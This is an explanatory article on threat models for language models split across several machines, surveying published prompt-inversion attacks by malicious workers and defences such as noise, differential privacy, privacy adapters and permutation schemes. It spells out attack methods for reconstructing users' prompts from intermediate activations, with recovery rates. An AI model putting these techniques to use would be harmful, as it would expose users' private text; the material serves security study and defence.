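# Threat models for language models served across several machines: malicious nodes, exposed caches and channel attacks

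## How a model is split across machines and what a threat model must state

A large language model continues text by repeatedly computing which word fragments are likely to come next and adding one. Nearly all of the program consists of weights, the numbers set during training. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 GB, several times the memory of a gaming graphics card. Operators therefore tend to spread a large model over several machines, which pass intermediate results to one another over a network.

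An attacker could use any of those machines, or any cable between them, to read the user's text, tamper with the answer or stop the service. In a threat model, a system's designers state which of these attacks they intend to prevent. They specify what they want to protect, who might attack it, from which position and with what powers, and whom they trust. Calling a system "private" or "secure" means little without these details, and researchers who study distributed inference (running a trained model across several machines) specify them quite differently.

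### One request through four workers

Suppose four machines share a model with the shape of Meta's Llama 2 70B, each holding 20 of its 80 layers, or about 35 GB of weights. The model uses 16-bit numbers throughout and has a hidden size of 8,192, meaning that each layer takes in and puts out 8,192 numbers per token (a word or piece of a word). Any machine that helps serve the model is a node, and a node that computes one part of the model, such as a block of layers, is a worker. The user's own computer, the client, keeps only the small parts at the start and end of the model. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of the same name that uses this arrangement across a network of volunteers' graphics processors (GPUs).

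Suppose the user sends a prompt of 10,000 tokens. The client looks up each token in the embedding table, which holds one vector of 8,192 numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and sends the vectors to Worker 1. Worker 1 runs them through layers 1 to 20 and produces 10,000 new vectors of the same length, one per token. The vectors passed from one part of the model to the next are called activations. Worker 2 runs them through layers 21 to 40, Worker 3 through layers 41 to 60, and Worker 4 through layers 61 to 80. Worker 4 returns its output to the client, where the output head turns the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. The client picks one as the first token of the answer.

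Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spots of Detection*, write the chain as a composition of functions. If M₀ is the embedding, M₁ to M₄ are the workers' blocks and M_out is the output head, the distribution over the next token for a prompt x is

p(· | x) = M_out(M₄(M₃(M₂(M₁(M₀(x)))))).

Worker i receives the activation hᵢ₋₁ and sends on hᵢ = Mᵢ(hᵢ₋₁). No worker receives the prompt x, so its privacy depends on whether someone can recover x from an activation. This attack, called prompt inversion, often succeeds.

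One activation is 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes each, or 16,384 bytes per token at each boundary, so the whole prompt comes to about 164 MB each time it moves from one worker to the next. Published figures agree with this kind of calculation. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) gives 24 KiB per token for a wider model, with 12,288 numbers per token. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement of 416 KB per stage on a 30-billion-weight model handling 32 requests at once, or 13 KB per request. A real system may send less. Petals, for example, halves the traffic by compressing activations before sending them.

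This single pass over the whole prompt is the prefill. While it runs, each worker also stores something. Every layer contains a step called attention, through which a token's vector picks up information from the tokens before it. For this the layer computes two further vectors from each token, a key, against which it compares later tokens, and a value, which it mixes into them. Keys and values of old tokens do not change, so the workers keep them. The store is the KV cache. In the example model each layer has 8 key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention step) of 128 numbers each, which makes the cache

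2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token,

where the first 2 stands for key and value and the last for the bytes in a 16-bit number. For 10,000 tokens that is about 3.3 GB, a quarter of it on each worker. Gordić (2025), in *Inside vLLM*, a walk-through of a popular open-source serving program, gives the same formula for one layer and a block of 16 tokens, the unit in which vLLM hands out memory. Here such a block takes 64 KiB.

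The model then generates the answer token by token, which is called decoding. The client embeds each token it picks and sends the resulting vector down the chain, and the workers combine it with their stored keys and values. One activation crosses each link for every new token, so a 500-token answer sends about 8 MB over each link, a twentieth of the amount sent for the prompt.

| Data | Where it is | Per token | For 10,000 tokens |
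|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | on each link between workers | 16,384 bytes | about 164 MB |
| KV cache of 20 layers | in one worker's memory | 81,920 bytes | about 819 MB |
| KV cache of 80 layers | across all four workers | 327,680 bytes | about 3.3 GB |

A worker can discard an activation as soon as it has passed it on, but it keeps the cache, which covers every token so far, for the whole session. Without the cache, generation would be much slower because the workers would have to recompute the earlier tokens at every step. Borzunov and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 7-billion-weight model split into four stages. With 1,024 tokens, recomputing ran at 0.89 steps per second and their caching method at 10.7.

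### Other ways to divide the work

Pipeline parallelism splits a model by layers, so that each worker holds a block of consecutive layers. The main alternative, tensor parallelism, splits the arithmetic inside each layer over several processors, which must all exchange and combine their results before the next layer can start. For the example model, tensor parallelism requires at least 80 rounds of exchange per token, while the pipeline requires three handovers between workers. Chen and colleagues conclude that tensor parallelism does not suit the open internet and belongs inside one machine or a tightly connected group. In practice people mix the two, so a "worker" in the pipeline may be a box of several GPUs running tensor parallelism among themselves.

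Even a pipeline spends a larger share of inference time on communication when its nodes are far apart. Chen and colleagues measured a share of 17.8% for three nodes joined by 45 Gbit/s Ethernet, and 56.6% for nodes with the same GPU model at sites in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

Large operators can also split the work by phase. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, while decoding mostly waits for memory, so the two phases favour different hardware. *Splitwise*, from Microsoft, and *DistServe*, both of 2024, built disaggregated serving on this difference, according to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026). One group of machines does the prefill and sends the KV cache to another group, which does the decoding. In a plain pipeline, the cache never leaves the worker that wrote it and only activations cross the network, as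 *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Disaggregation sends the full 3.3 GB cache across the network, which takes about 0.6 seconds on a 45 Gbit/s link but more than four minutes on a 100 Mbit/s home connection. This layout, and the exposure that comes with it, is therefore a matter for data centres.

With prefix caching, when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server reuses the earlier KV cache for the shared part instead of repeating the prefill. A company chatbot that opens every conversation with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions can compute their KV cache once, store the resulting 655 MB, and reuse it for every customer. But data that one user's request put in memory then affects how the server handles another user's request.

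### The parts of a threat model

A threat model starts with the assets to be protected. The prompt may contain medical notes or source code, and the answer often repeats much of it, so both may need to be kept secret. Separately, the answer must be correct. Weights matter as an asset if they are proprietary, but hardly at all if anyone can download them. Availability is also an asset, meaning that the service responds.

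A threat model must also state the attacker's position, which determines what he can see or do in the four-worker example. Someone who controls Worker 3 sees the activations that leave layer 40, the KV cache of layers 41 to 60, and the weights of those layers. A fellow user sees only the answers to his own requests and how long they take, so he has to rely on a side channel, which is information given away by timing, size or some other by-product rather than by the content itself. A network observer sees the lengths and times of packets, and also their content if the links are unencrypted, which is a common default inside serving clusters. An observer who can also send packets may be able to exploit deserialisation, the step that turns bytes received over a network back into program objects, because a careless implementation may run code hidden in the bytes. The machine operator has the most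 access, because whoever owns the computer that hosts a worker can normally read all of its memory, even when the worker's software runs as intended.

An attacker's powers consist of what it may do and what it knows. An honest-but-curious attacker follows the protocol but tries to learn from whatever data it handles. A malicious attacker may also depart from the protocol, for instance by altering results. A white-box attacker knows all the model's weights, while a grey-box attacker knows only some of them, such as those of the public base model without a customer's private adjustments. The white-box assumption holds for networks that serve freely downloadable models, since anyone can obtain the weights.

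An attacker may aim to read data, alter it or stop the service. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) classes reading as a privacy threat, and altering, stopping or merely slowing the work as utility threats.

A threat model must also state who is trusted. Qu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both study a model split by layers, with one bad participant who may know all the weights, but their threat models otherwise differ considerably. In Qu and colleagues, the attacker is honest-but-curious and wants the prompt. They consider a single attacker because several colluding ones would see more and have an easier task. They also test a grey-box version, in which the client has fine-tuned the model by adding a small set of extra weights and each participant receives only its own share of them. In Shi and colleagues,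 the attacker is malicious and wants to silence the model without anyone finding out which worker did it. This attacker knows how the layers are divided but not how the system checks its workers, and authenticated links prevent tampering with what other parties send.

Qu and colleagues do not consider a malicious first participant, because they assume the client holds the first share of the layers. In the four-worker example, that would put 20 layers and 35 GB on the user's own machine. In Petals, the client holds under 3% of the weights of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, and a stranger runs layer 1. That stranger receives embeddings that no layer has processed, which a lookup can turn back into text. Borzunov and colleagues say that whoever serves the first layers can recover the input tokens. A result that assumes the client runs the first layers may therefore understate the danger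 when a stranger runs them.

Changing a single assumption can also change which defence is useful. Suppose the four workers are in one company's building, the company trusts its staff, and the designers fear only an eavesdropper on the cables. Encrypting the links protects against the eavesdropper, except through side channels. Now suppose Worker 3 belongs to someone else, who runs it correctly but keeps a copy of all the data it receives. Encrypting the links doesn't protect the data from this owner, because Worker 3 has to decrypt each 16,384-byte activation before multiplying it by the weights. The designers now also need either a method that lets Worker 3 compute on data it cannot read, or hardware that prevents its owner from accessing its memory.

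### The families of defence

Encryption scrambles data in transit or in storage so that only holders of a key can read it. Computation on concealed data lets a worker compute on inputs that cryptography or random masking hides from it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data from the machine's operator. It provides attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code the area is running. An execution check tests whether a worker did its assigned computation. Isolation separates users, for example by not reusing one customer's KV cache for another.

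Another difficulty with execution checks is attribution, which means identifying the worker responsible for a wrong result. A network that detects a wrong result without attributing it can discard the result but cannot remove the worker.

These families cannot replace one another. A worker can pass every execution check and still copy prompts, and concealing the data it computes on does not stop it from returning nonsense.

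### Three deployments

In the first deployment, one operator runs the whole cluster. It owns or controls the machines, the network between them and usually the weights, and it can use every layout described above, including prefix caching and disaggregation. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) names ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Codex as the services that brought language models into large-scale use. Each looks like a single operator to its users, even where another firm owns some of the hardware. Users have to trust the operator with their text, because the operator's front end receives it. The remaining threats are other users, intruders on the internal network and the occasional compromised machine.

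A business that wants to run an open or privately fine-tuned model without buying GPUs can rent cloud machines. The business then controls the software, but a cloud company controls the hardware, so the threat model has to mention that company. Other customers may be using the same hardware. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of serving in data centres, lists prompts leaking between customers and snooping through side channels among the risks of sharing memory and KV caches, and treats TEEs as a way to keep customers apart. A business may well decide to trust its cloud provider, as many do with their databases, but its threat model should say so, because that decision determines whether TEEs are worth paying for.

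The third deployment is an open network of strangers, with Petals as the standard example. According to the package page from BigScience, the research collaboration behind Petals, a participant loads a few layers and joins a network of people serving the rest. Each server announces which layers it holds in a directory spread over the participants' machines. The client checks the directory, measures how quickly servers respond, and picks the fastest chain that covers all the layers. It does not consider whether servers are trusted unless the user restricts the list by hand.

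Strangers also switch their machines off, so the client in Petals keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage. When a server disappears, the client finds another with the same layers and sends it the whole history, which the new server uses to rebuild the KV cache. This recovery method works well, but in a long session it may send the activations for the same prompt to several strangers in turn.

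Borzunov and colleagues measured the speed of such a network. They ran Llama 2 70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on three servers with one 16 GB GPU each, and got about 2.3 tokens per second on a fast network and 1.6 on a slow one. BLOOM ran at 0.83 tokens per second on 14 personal and university servers across Europe and North America. Parallax, a newer system that Tong and colleagues at the company Gradient and two universities tested on real volunteer machines, reached up to 3.6 times the throughput of earlier decentralised systems.

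That is still slow for conversation, which affects who uses open networks in 2026. Chen and colleagues intend their own system, BloomBee, for work that can wait, such as processing large batches of documents, generating automated reports, captioning photos and helping with creative writing. Researchers and hobbyists with idle GPUs are the natural contributors, and a few start-ups are trying to build a business on the idea. Development of Petals may have slowed or stopped. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, last synchronised its entry for Petals in spring 2025, the latest code change was from September 2024. The design remains relevant, since Chen and colleagues still measure BloomBee against it.

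In an open network, anyone who signs up can take any position in the threat model. Borzunov and colleagues assume that many independent parties run the servers and that some will return wrong results, either out of malice or, if the network pays for work, to get paid without doing it. For sensitive data, they advise using only trusted servers or setting up an isolated Petals network among people who know each other. This is sound advice, but following it means giving up the strangers' GPUs that made the open network attractive.

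## A worker that reads the activations passing through it

In the four-worker example, Worker 3 receives 8,192 numbers for every token of the prompt, runs its layers and passes the result on. Suppose its owner also saves a copy of everything it receives. The user would not notice, since the answer would still be correct and arrive on time, and the owner could spend days analyzing the copy afterwards. Qu and colleagues measured how much of the prompt such an owner could reconstruct.

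The attacker could reconstruct most of the text. In the main test, four participants shared Llama-65B, a Meta model with 80 layers. The attacker came last, so he saw activations that had passed through 60 layers. On 150 airline reviews from the Skytrax collection, he recovered 88.4% of the tokens, counting only correct tokens in the correct position. The best earlier method recovered 22.8%.

### Why earlier methods failed on deep models

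Some earlier methods train a second model to write out the text behind an embedding. Qu and colleagues adapted two of them to Llama-65B and got 22.8% and 14.8%. They attribute these results to errors that accumulate over a long text, because the second model uses the activation only at the start and then continues from its own output.

Other methods search for the prompt. The attacker, who has the weights, guesses a prompt, runs it through the same layers, compares the result with the activation he received, and adjusts the guess. Tokens are discrete, so he cannot change one slightly. A 2020 method by Song and Raghunathan therefore treated each guessed token as a blend of every token in the vocabulary. It used softmax to turn a list of scores into the proportions of the blend, and gradient descent to adjust the scores. On Llama-7B, this recovered 0.4% of tokens after 4 layers and none after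 8.

Qu and colleagues prove that the optimization stalls because the gradient for each token's score contains that token's own share as a factor. Llama's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the average share is 1/32,000 and the adjustments nearly vanish. They put the average gradient for Llama-7B below 0.00002.

Adjusting the embedding vectors directly, without the blend, avoids this problem but creates another. A deep model is so non-linear that many different inputs produce almost the same activation, and most of those inputs are not the embeddings of any text. A search from a random start tends to end at one of these non-text inputs. Qu and colleagues ran this plain search on Llama-65B, rounded each vector to the nearest token, and recovered 38.5% of the tokens.

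### The two stages of the attack

Their first stage keeps the search near real text. Write A for the activation the attacker received and F for the computation of all the layers before his. He starts with one random vector per token and adjusts the vectors v to minimise

‖F(v) − A‖² + λ · Σᵢ minₜ ‖vᵢ − E(t)‖².

The first term measures how far the guess lands from A after passing through the layers. The second measures, for each position i, how far vᵢ is from E(t), the embedding of the nearest real token t, and λ sets its weight. He would ideally penalise the distance to the true embeddings, but he doesn't know them, so he uses the distance to the nearest real token, the best substitute he can compute. After 2,000 steps of this constrained search, rounding to the nearest token gives 54.9%.

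Rounding ignores A, however, and the second stage brings it back in. Attention in these models looks only backwards, so the activation at position j depends on tokens 1 to j and on nothing later. The attacker can therefore settle the tokens from left to right. At each position he tries a candidate t after the tokens he has already recovered, runs the layers, and keeps the candidate whose activation comes closest to the one he received:

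x̂ⱼ = argminₜ ‖F(E(x̂₁, …, x̂ⱼ₋₁, t))ⱼ − Aⱼ‖².

If he tried the whole vocabulary, the true token would give a distance of zero and he would recover the prompt exactly, unless some other token produced the same activation. But that would take 32,000 trials per prompt token on a 65-billion-weight model. Qu and colleagues cut the candidates to about 20, made up of the ten tokens nearest to the first-stage vector and ten that a small language model, Llama-7B, predicts are likely to come next. The language model helps with punctuation and words like "of", whose embeddings are easy to confuse but which are predictable from context.

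This shortlist contained the right token 89.5% of the time, and when it did, the comparison picked that token 99.2% of the time. Almost all the errors come from the shortlist, although doubling both halves barely helped. Wrong tokens also seem to do little harm to the recovery of later ones. In the two reconstructions shown in the paper, the opening words are garbled (flight JP650 became "pp250"), but the rest is nearly perfect.

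An attacker earlier in the chain recovers slightly more. The second of the four participants, who has 20 layers to undo, recovered 92.0% of the tokens, and the third, with 40 layers, recovered 90.5%. With five participants, the last had 64 layers to undo and recovered 87.5%. The last participant recovered 92.8% when the model was Llama 2 70B, the one in the four-worker example.

Token accuracy can overstate what the attacker learns, because a name often takes several tokens and one wrong token makes the whole name wrong. The attacker completely recovered 66% of names and other key terms in the airline reviews, but about 96% in medical records and European Court of Human Rights cases, so these errors do little to protect sensitive text.

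In the grey-box test, the client had fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which adds small matrices to the base weights. The attacker could not see the matrices added to other participants' layers, so he first assumed they were zero and reconstructed the prompt. He then adjusted his estimate of the matrices to fit that prompt, and repeated the cycle five times. He recovered 85.4% of tokens on Guanaco-65B, a chatbot built on Llama, and about 90% on two 30-billion-weight models, so private fine-tuning of this kind hardly protects the prompt.

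### Attackers who never see the weights

Qu and colleagues' attacker needs the weights of the layers before his. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't require them. The attacker runs a server in a network like Petals and also uses the network as an ordinary client. He sends his own prompts through a chain that includes his server, so he gets activations for text he already knows.

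The attack works because the activation vector at position i depends far more on the token at i than on the tokens before it. Luo and colleagues ran two sentences that differed only in the fourth word, "dog" or "cat". After the first layer, the vectors differed greatly at the fourth position and only slightly after it. Vectors for the same token therefore form clusters, and a small neural network can learn to identify the token from one vector. The network doesn't use its guesses for neighbouring tokens, so an error at one position cannot spread and the length of the prompt makes no difference.

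This attacker recovered over 90% of tokens at every layer tested when it had unlimited queries and practice text from the same domain as the victim's prompts. The practice text was about 2.4 million tokens, which Luo and colleagues price at $3 to $6 at commercial rates of the time.

The attack was at first much less accurate when the classifier was trained on text from a different domain than the prompts. On GPT-2, a classifier trained on Wikipedia recovered 98% of Wikipedia prompts from the activations leaving layer 32, but only 61% of prompts from a question-answering dataset, because it had never seen about a quarter of their tokens. The attacker can cover the missing tokens by sending random token sequences that end in them. This takes about 73 million tokens of queries, and it brought accuracy back to between 81% and 98% on a dataset of prompts containing personal details, depending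 on the model and the layer.

The weakest attacker that Luo and colleagues tested has no practice text and is limited to one query token per vocabulary entry, or 32,064 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5. He labels the vectors he is sure of by their nearest neighbours, trains a classifier on those, and uses a language model to choose among the most likely candidates for the rest. On Wikipedia passages, the attacker recovered 92% of the text after the first layer, 40% after 17 layers and 14% after all 32. With 16 times as many queries, recovery after all 32 layers rose to 31%.

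Luo and colleagues tested the attack only on small models, with at most 3.8 billion weights and 36 layers. They expect it to work on larger models because they saw the same clusters in an 80-layer Llama model, but they did not run the attack on that model.

### A simpler attack near the start of the model

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, again consider an attacker who knows every weight. They study split inference, in which the user's device runs the first few layers and a server runs the rest. Their attack, ActInv, uses the same plain search, with no penalty term or helper model. It starts from randomly chosen token embeddings, adjusts them together until their activations match those the server received, and then rounds each embedding to the nearest token.

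When the model was cut after its fifth layer, the attack recovered at least 98% of the tokens in most tests. The tests used Qwen3 and Falcon3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion weights, and the prompts were general questions and messages from patients to doctors. On Qwen3-8B, ActInv scored 99.5% in 7.2 minutes per prompt on a single gaming GPU, compared with 98.5% in 9.6 minutes for Qu and colleagues' method.

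Fan and Wang conclude that inverting prompts is easier than earlier work suggested. That is true when the model is cut after five layers, but it doesn't follow for a cut after 60. At that depth, Qu and colleagues' own version of the plain search reached only 38.5%, and the rest of their method added the other 50 percentage points.

In the same comparison, Luo and colleagues' classifier scored only 43%. The low score is probably due more to how Fan and Wang trained the classifier than to the method, because others have since trained the same kind of classifier on a Llama model cut after four layers and recovered about 90% of tokens.

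| Attack | What the attacker needs | Activations attacked | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, white-box | all the weights before his own layers | after 16 to 64 of 80 layers | 87–93% |
| Qu and colleagues, grey-box | the base weights and his own share of the fine-tuning | those reaching the last of four participants | 85–90% |
| Luo and colleagues, matching practice text | no weights; about 2.4 million query tokens | from the first layer to the last | over 90% |
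| Luo and colleagues, other practice text | no weights; about 73 million query tokens | from the first layer to the last | 81–98% |
| Luo and colleagues, minimal queries | no weights; one query token per vocabulary entry | from the first layer to the last | 92% falling to 14% on Phi-3.5 |
| Fan and Wang | all the weights in the client's layers | after 5 layers | 92–99.9% |

### Learning about a person without rebuilding the text

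An attacker may want only a particular fact rather than the prompt's wording, such as which illness a patient has or where a customer is flying. Qu and colleagues thought this kind of attack was unlikely to matter in practice, because a long prompt often mentions several places or people and the attacker could not tell which was the right one.

*Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are evidence against this. The attacker lists candidate values, such as place names, and finds the one that best matches the prompt's activations. Earlier attacks of this type relied on a collection of activations already labelled with the corresponding attributes, but this attack does not need one.

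Activations within a layer tend to point in similar directions, which makes them hard to compare directly, so the method corrects for this layer by layer. The model may also split one name into several tokens, so the method slides a window along the prompt and compares groups of vectors. In the best results across three models, the top candidate was correct 99.7% of the time on medical records, 98.0% on airline reviews and 98.6% on human rights cases. These percentages aren't comparable with those in the table, because choosing from a list is easier than reconstructing free text. They do suggest that a defence can prevent an attacker from recovering much of the wording and still leave the sensitive facts readable.

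### Where the attacks weaken

Depth alone protects prompts very little. Qu and colleagues' attacker lost under four points between layer 20 and layer 60. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, trained Luo-style classifiers on medical text in Llama 2 7B and recovered 84.7% of tokens after layer 4 and 81.1% after layer 16. Depth mainly hinders an attacker who has no weights and few queries. An operator with a private model could therefore benefit somewhat from limiting queries and keeping outsiders away from the early layers. These measures don't help a network serving a public model, since anyone can download the weights and practise the attack privately.

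The classifier attacks also require the attacker to match his own text to the activations it produces. Luo and colleagues suggest that a coordinator could collect prompts of equal length from many users and submit them in shuffled order, so that the attacker couldn't tell which activations came from his text. This might suit batch jobs that can wait, but not Petals, where each client talks to the servers directly. It also doesn't stop an attacker who has the weights, because he doesn't need to submit queries of his own.

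Long prompts may be harder for the search attacks. Fan and Wang's prompts averaged 36 tokens in one dataset and 112 in the other, and they estimate that the work in each step grows with the square of the length. A prompt of 10,000 tokens would then take thousands of times as long. The work in the classifier attack grows only in proportion to the length.

### Adding noise

The obvious defence is to add noise to the activations before sending them. Qu and colleagues had each participant add Gaussian noise, which consists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve of width σ. The attacker still recovered 87.7% of tokens at σ = 0.1 and 79.5% at σ = 1. They judged the answers by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 5 means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among five equally likely tokens. The noise at σ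 = 1 harmed the answers far more than it hindered the attack, raising their perplexity from 4.8 to 14.2.

The same noise strength σ can have very different effects on different models. Fan and Wang added noise of strength 1 to the activations leaving the client, and ActInv's precision (the share of its output that was correct) fell to under 4% on Qwen3-0.6B but only to 79% on Falcon3-1B. This is probably because some models produce much larger activations than others, and the same noise distorts larger activations less. When the noise stopped the attack, it also ruined the answer. In one example, the user asked why some people enjoy horror films and the model explained when an investment is profitable.

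Rounding the activations also trades model quality for privacy. With 8 bits per number, Qu and colleagues' attacker still recovered 78.9% of tokens, so compressing traffic this far shouldn't count as a privacy measure. With 4 bits, the attacker recovered 28.9%, but the model's perplexity reached 28.3.

Random noise is wasteful because much of it falls in directions that don't confuse the attacker. Fan and Wang therefore propose PriPert, which computes a perturbation for each activation that disrupts reconstruction as much as possible while changing the server's output as little as possible. They report that it hampers ActInv considerably more than the usual defences, with a small loss of quality.

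### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the blurring into a guarantee. A mechanism M satisfies the version used for embeddings if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(η·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

where d is the distance between the inputs and η sets the strength. A small η forces the outputs for different tokens to look alike, so anyone who sees an output can say little about which token produced it. It also requires more noise.

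Luo and colleagues tested Split-and-Denoise, an existing method of this type in which the client adds noise to the token embeddings. On GPT-2, it cut their strongest attacker's success rate from over 94% to about 5% at η = 100, and to between 5% and 7% at the weaker setting of η = 500.

The noise also ruined the model's output. Luo and colleagues compared it with the undisturbed output on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and anything under 0.5 is poor. The scores were 0.24 and 0.28, and the model mostly repeated the word "The". Split-and-Denoise was designed for services that return an embedding, and text generation is a harsher test. Even so, there is no reason to expect a model trained on clean embeddings to handle inputs this noisy, and a weaker η would remove the protection that makes the method worth using.

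### Training the activations to reveal less

Noorbakhsh and colleagues try to remove information selectively. In their set-up, the user's device runs the first four layers and a server runs the rest. After each of these four layers they insert a privacy adapter, a small trained module that compresses every activation into far fewer numbers (256, for instance) and expands it again. The rest of the model stays frozen.

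They train the adapters against an opponent. The opponent learns to name each token from the protected activation, while the adapters learn to make it fail and still let the server predict the next token. A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the privacy goal counts against the prediction goal. The quantity they want to lower is the mutual information I(A; x), the amount that the activation A reveals about the prompt x. For a prompt of n tokens they derive the bound

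P(exact recovery) ≤ (I(A; x) + 1) / log|𝒳ⁿ|,

where 𝒳ⁿ is the set of possible prompts of that length.

The bound holds for every attack, but it is of little use unless I(A; x) is small, and the narrow module cannot ensure that by itself. At 16 bits each, 256 numbers can carry 4,096 bits per token, while identifying one token out of 32,000 takes only about 15 bits. The protection has to come from training, and only experiments can show how strong that protection is.

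Many trainable add-ons, including LoRA, add a correction to the activation and leave the original in the sum. A theoretical result shows that if the correction is small enough that no two activations end up the same, all the information remains and an attacker can learn to undo the change. Noorbakhsh and colleagues built a defence of this kind that reduced the attacker it was trained against to about 50%, but a new attacker, trained from scratch on the protected activations, recovered over 85%. Their final adapters therefore replace the activation entirely. PriPert and any other defence that alters activations should also be tested against a new attacker trained on the protected activations.

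The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B against a newly trained Luo-style attacker. Each cell shows the share of tokens recovered, followed by the model's perplexity on the text. The adapters use 256 numbers.

| Defence | Airline reviews | Medical notes | Legal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% / 32.9 | 85.1% / 17.3 | 94.7% / 10.0 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 76.4% / 46.0 | 68.7% / 21.4 | 89.4% / 12.3 |
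| Laplace noise, 0.1 | 64.9% / 75.2 | 61.1% / 31.5 | 85.8% / 17.4 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.5 | 17.2% / 2,537 | 26.7% / 4,222 | 56.2% / 903 |
| Adapters, λ = 0.5 | 63.4% / 90.1 | 53.7% / 60.1 | 53.8% / 11.9 |
| Adapters, λ = 0.9 | 38.9% / 95.9 | 34.8% / 82.6 | 34.5% / 30.9 |

On legal text the adapters clearly beat noise. On airline reviews at λ = 0.5 they do no better than Laplace noise, which produces extreme values more often than bell-curve noise. Noorbakhsh and colleagues' comparison makes the adapters look stronger here because it uses the 50.8% scored by the attacker from training, while the new attacker reached 63.4%. At λ = 0.9 the adapters reach combinations of privacy and quality that none of the noise settings match, though the attacker still recovers more than a third of the tokens and perplexity roughly triples or worse. Small differences in the table mean little, since the adapter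 results come from separate runs in which the undefended model had a perplexity of 25.9 on medical notes.

The paper's main claim is that its defence reduces attack success by up to 35%. Elsewhere it uses the same figure for a gap between two kinds of token. At λ = 0.9, the attacker recovered common words and punctuation 30 to 35 points more often than all other tokens, which the paper counts as sensitive. A user would want the attacker to lose the rarer words first. In a sample review, the attacker recovered the praise for the food and the airline's name, "Austral", but turned the route "RUN-SEY" into "LAX-G and". However, the paper reports that the attacker recovered 54 to 58% of sensitive tokens in this setting, which is higher than any overall accuracy it lists for the same model and λ, so the two sets of figures cannot describe the same measurement.

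Noorbakhsh and colleagues also show that some tradeoff between privacy and quality is unavoidable. The activation A is computed from the prompt x alone, so it cannot carry more information about the next token y than it carries about the prompt: I(A; y) ≤ I(A; x). An activation that carried no information about the prompt would therefore be useless for continuing it. The inequality applies to what a worker can read, so it does not rule out methods that let the worker compute on concealed data, or hardware that prevents its owner from reading the data.

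Adapters add only 5.6% to 8.4% to the response time, but they require the client to run the first layers itself. In Petals, a stranger runs layer 1 and would receive the data before any adapter had processed it. A good laptop could hold four layers of Llama 2 70B, which take up about 7 GB. Qu and colleagues reported their attack to the developers of Petals and of LocalAI, another project that splits models across machines, 60 days before publication. They recommend that such projects warn users to keep sensitive information out of prompts.

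## Hiding the data from the workers that compute on it

Noise and privacy adapters hide a prompt by destroying some of the information in it, so they also make the answer worse. A client could instead disguise the activations reversibly, let the worker compute on the disguised numbers, and remove the disguise from the result. The disguise that takes the least computation is a permutation, which puts the numbers in a secret order. By the end of 2024, three research groups had proposed private inference schemes based on permutations. In 2025, researchers at the company Ritual and two universities recovered prompts from permuted activations almost perfectly.

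### Why a shuffle leaves the result intact

Suppose an activation has three numbers instead of 8,192, and the worker has to multiply it by a 3 × 3 table of weights:

x = (2, −1, 3)

W = rows (1, 0, 2), (3, 1, 0), (1, −1, 1)

xW = (2, −4, 7)

The client chooses a secret order, say third, first, second, and sends x′ = (3, 2, −1). The worker holds W′, a version of W with its rows and columns in the same secret order. The rows of W′ are (1, 1, −1), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 1). The worker computes x′W′ = (7, 2, −4), which is the true result in the secret order, and the client can then restore the original order.

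For any permutation matrix π, the same thing happens because ππᵀ is the identity matrix:

(xπ)(πᵀWπ) = xWπ.

The steps between the multiplications also work on shuffled numbers. ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns (7, 2, −4) into (7, 2, 0), and the client reorders this to (2, 0, 7), the same result as without shuffling. Softmax and layer normalisation use all the numbers in a row together, but each number gets the same result whatever the order. The worker therefore computes the exact answer with almost no overhead.

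The STIP scheme applies this to a whole model. A developer who owns the weights gives a server a permuted version and tells the user the secret order. The user sends permuted embeddings, the server runs the model as usual, and the user reorders the output. STIP exposes the true attention scores to the server because the permutations of the queries and keys cancel. A later scheme, Centaur, closes this leak with secret sharing, which splits each number into random-looking parts held by different parties. It still reveals permuted activations at the non-linear steps.

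PermLLM also combines secret sharing with permuted non-linear steps. For softmax and layer normalisation, it shuffles the numbers within each token's vector, then the order of the tokens. N tokens of d numbers each have N! · (d!)ᴺ possible arrangements. The designers of all three schemes argued that there were too many possible arrangements to search. *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* (Pal, Choi and colleagues) notes that even a single vector of 1,000 numbers has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders.

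### Nesa's equivariant encryption

The company Nesa makes a similar argument for a method it calls equivariant encryption. Buban, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Large Model Inference*, define it by the condition

decrypt(F(encrypt(p))) = F(p),

where p is the plain data and F is any linear operation or one of several supported non-linear functions. A secure server transforms the model once, and untrusted nodes then run the transformed model. The company claims near-zero added delay, the same accuracy as the plain model, and "complete server blindness".

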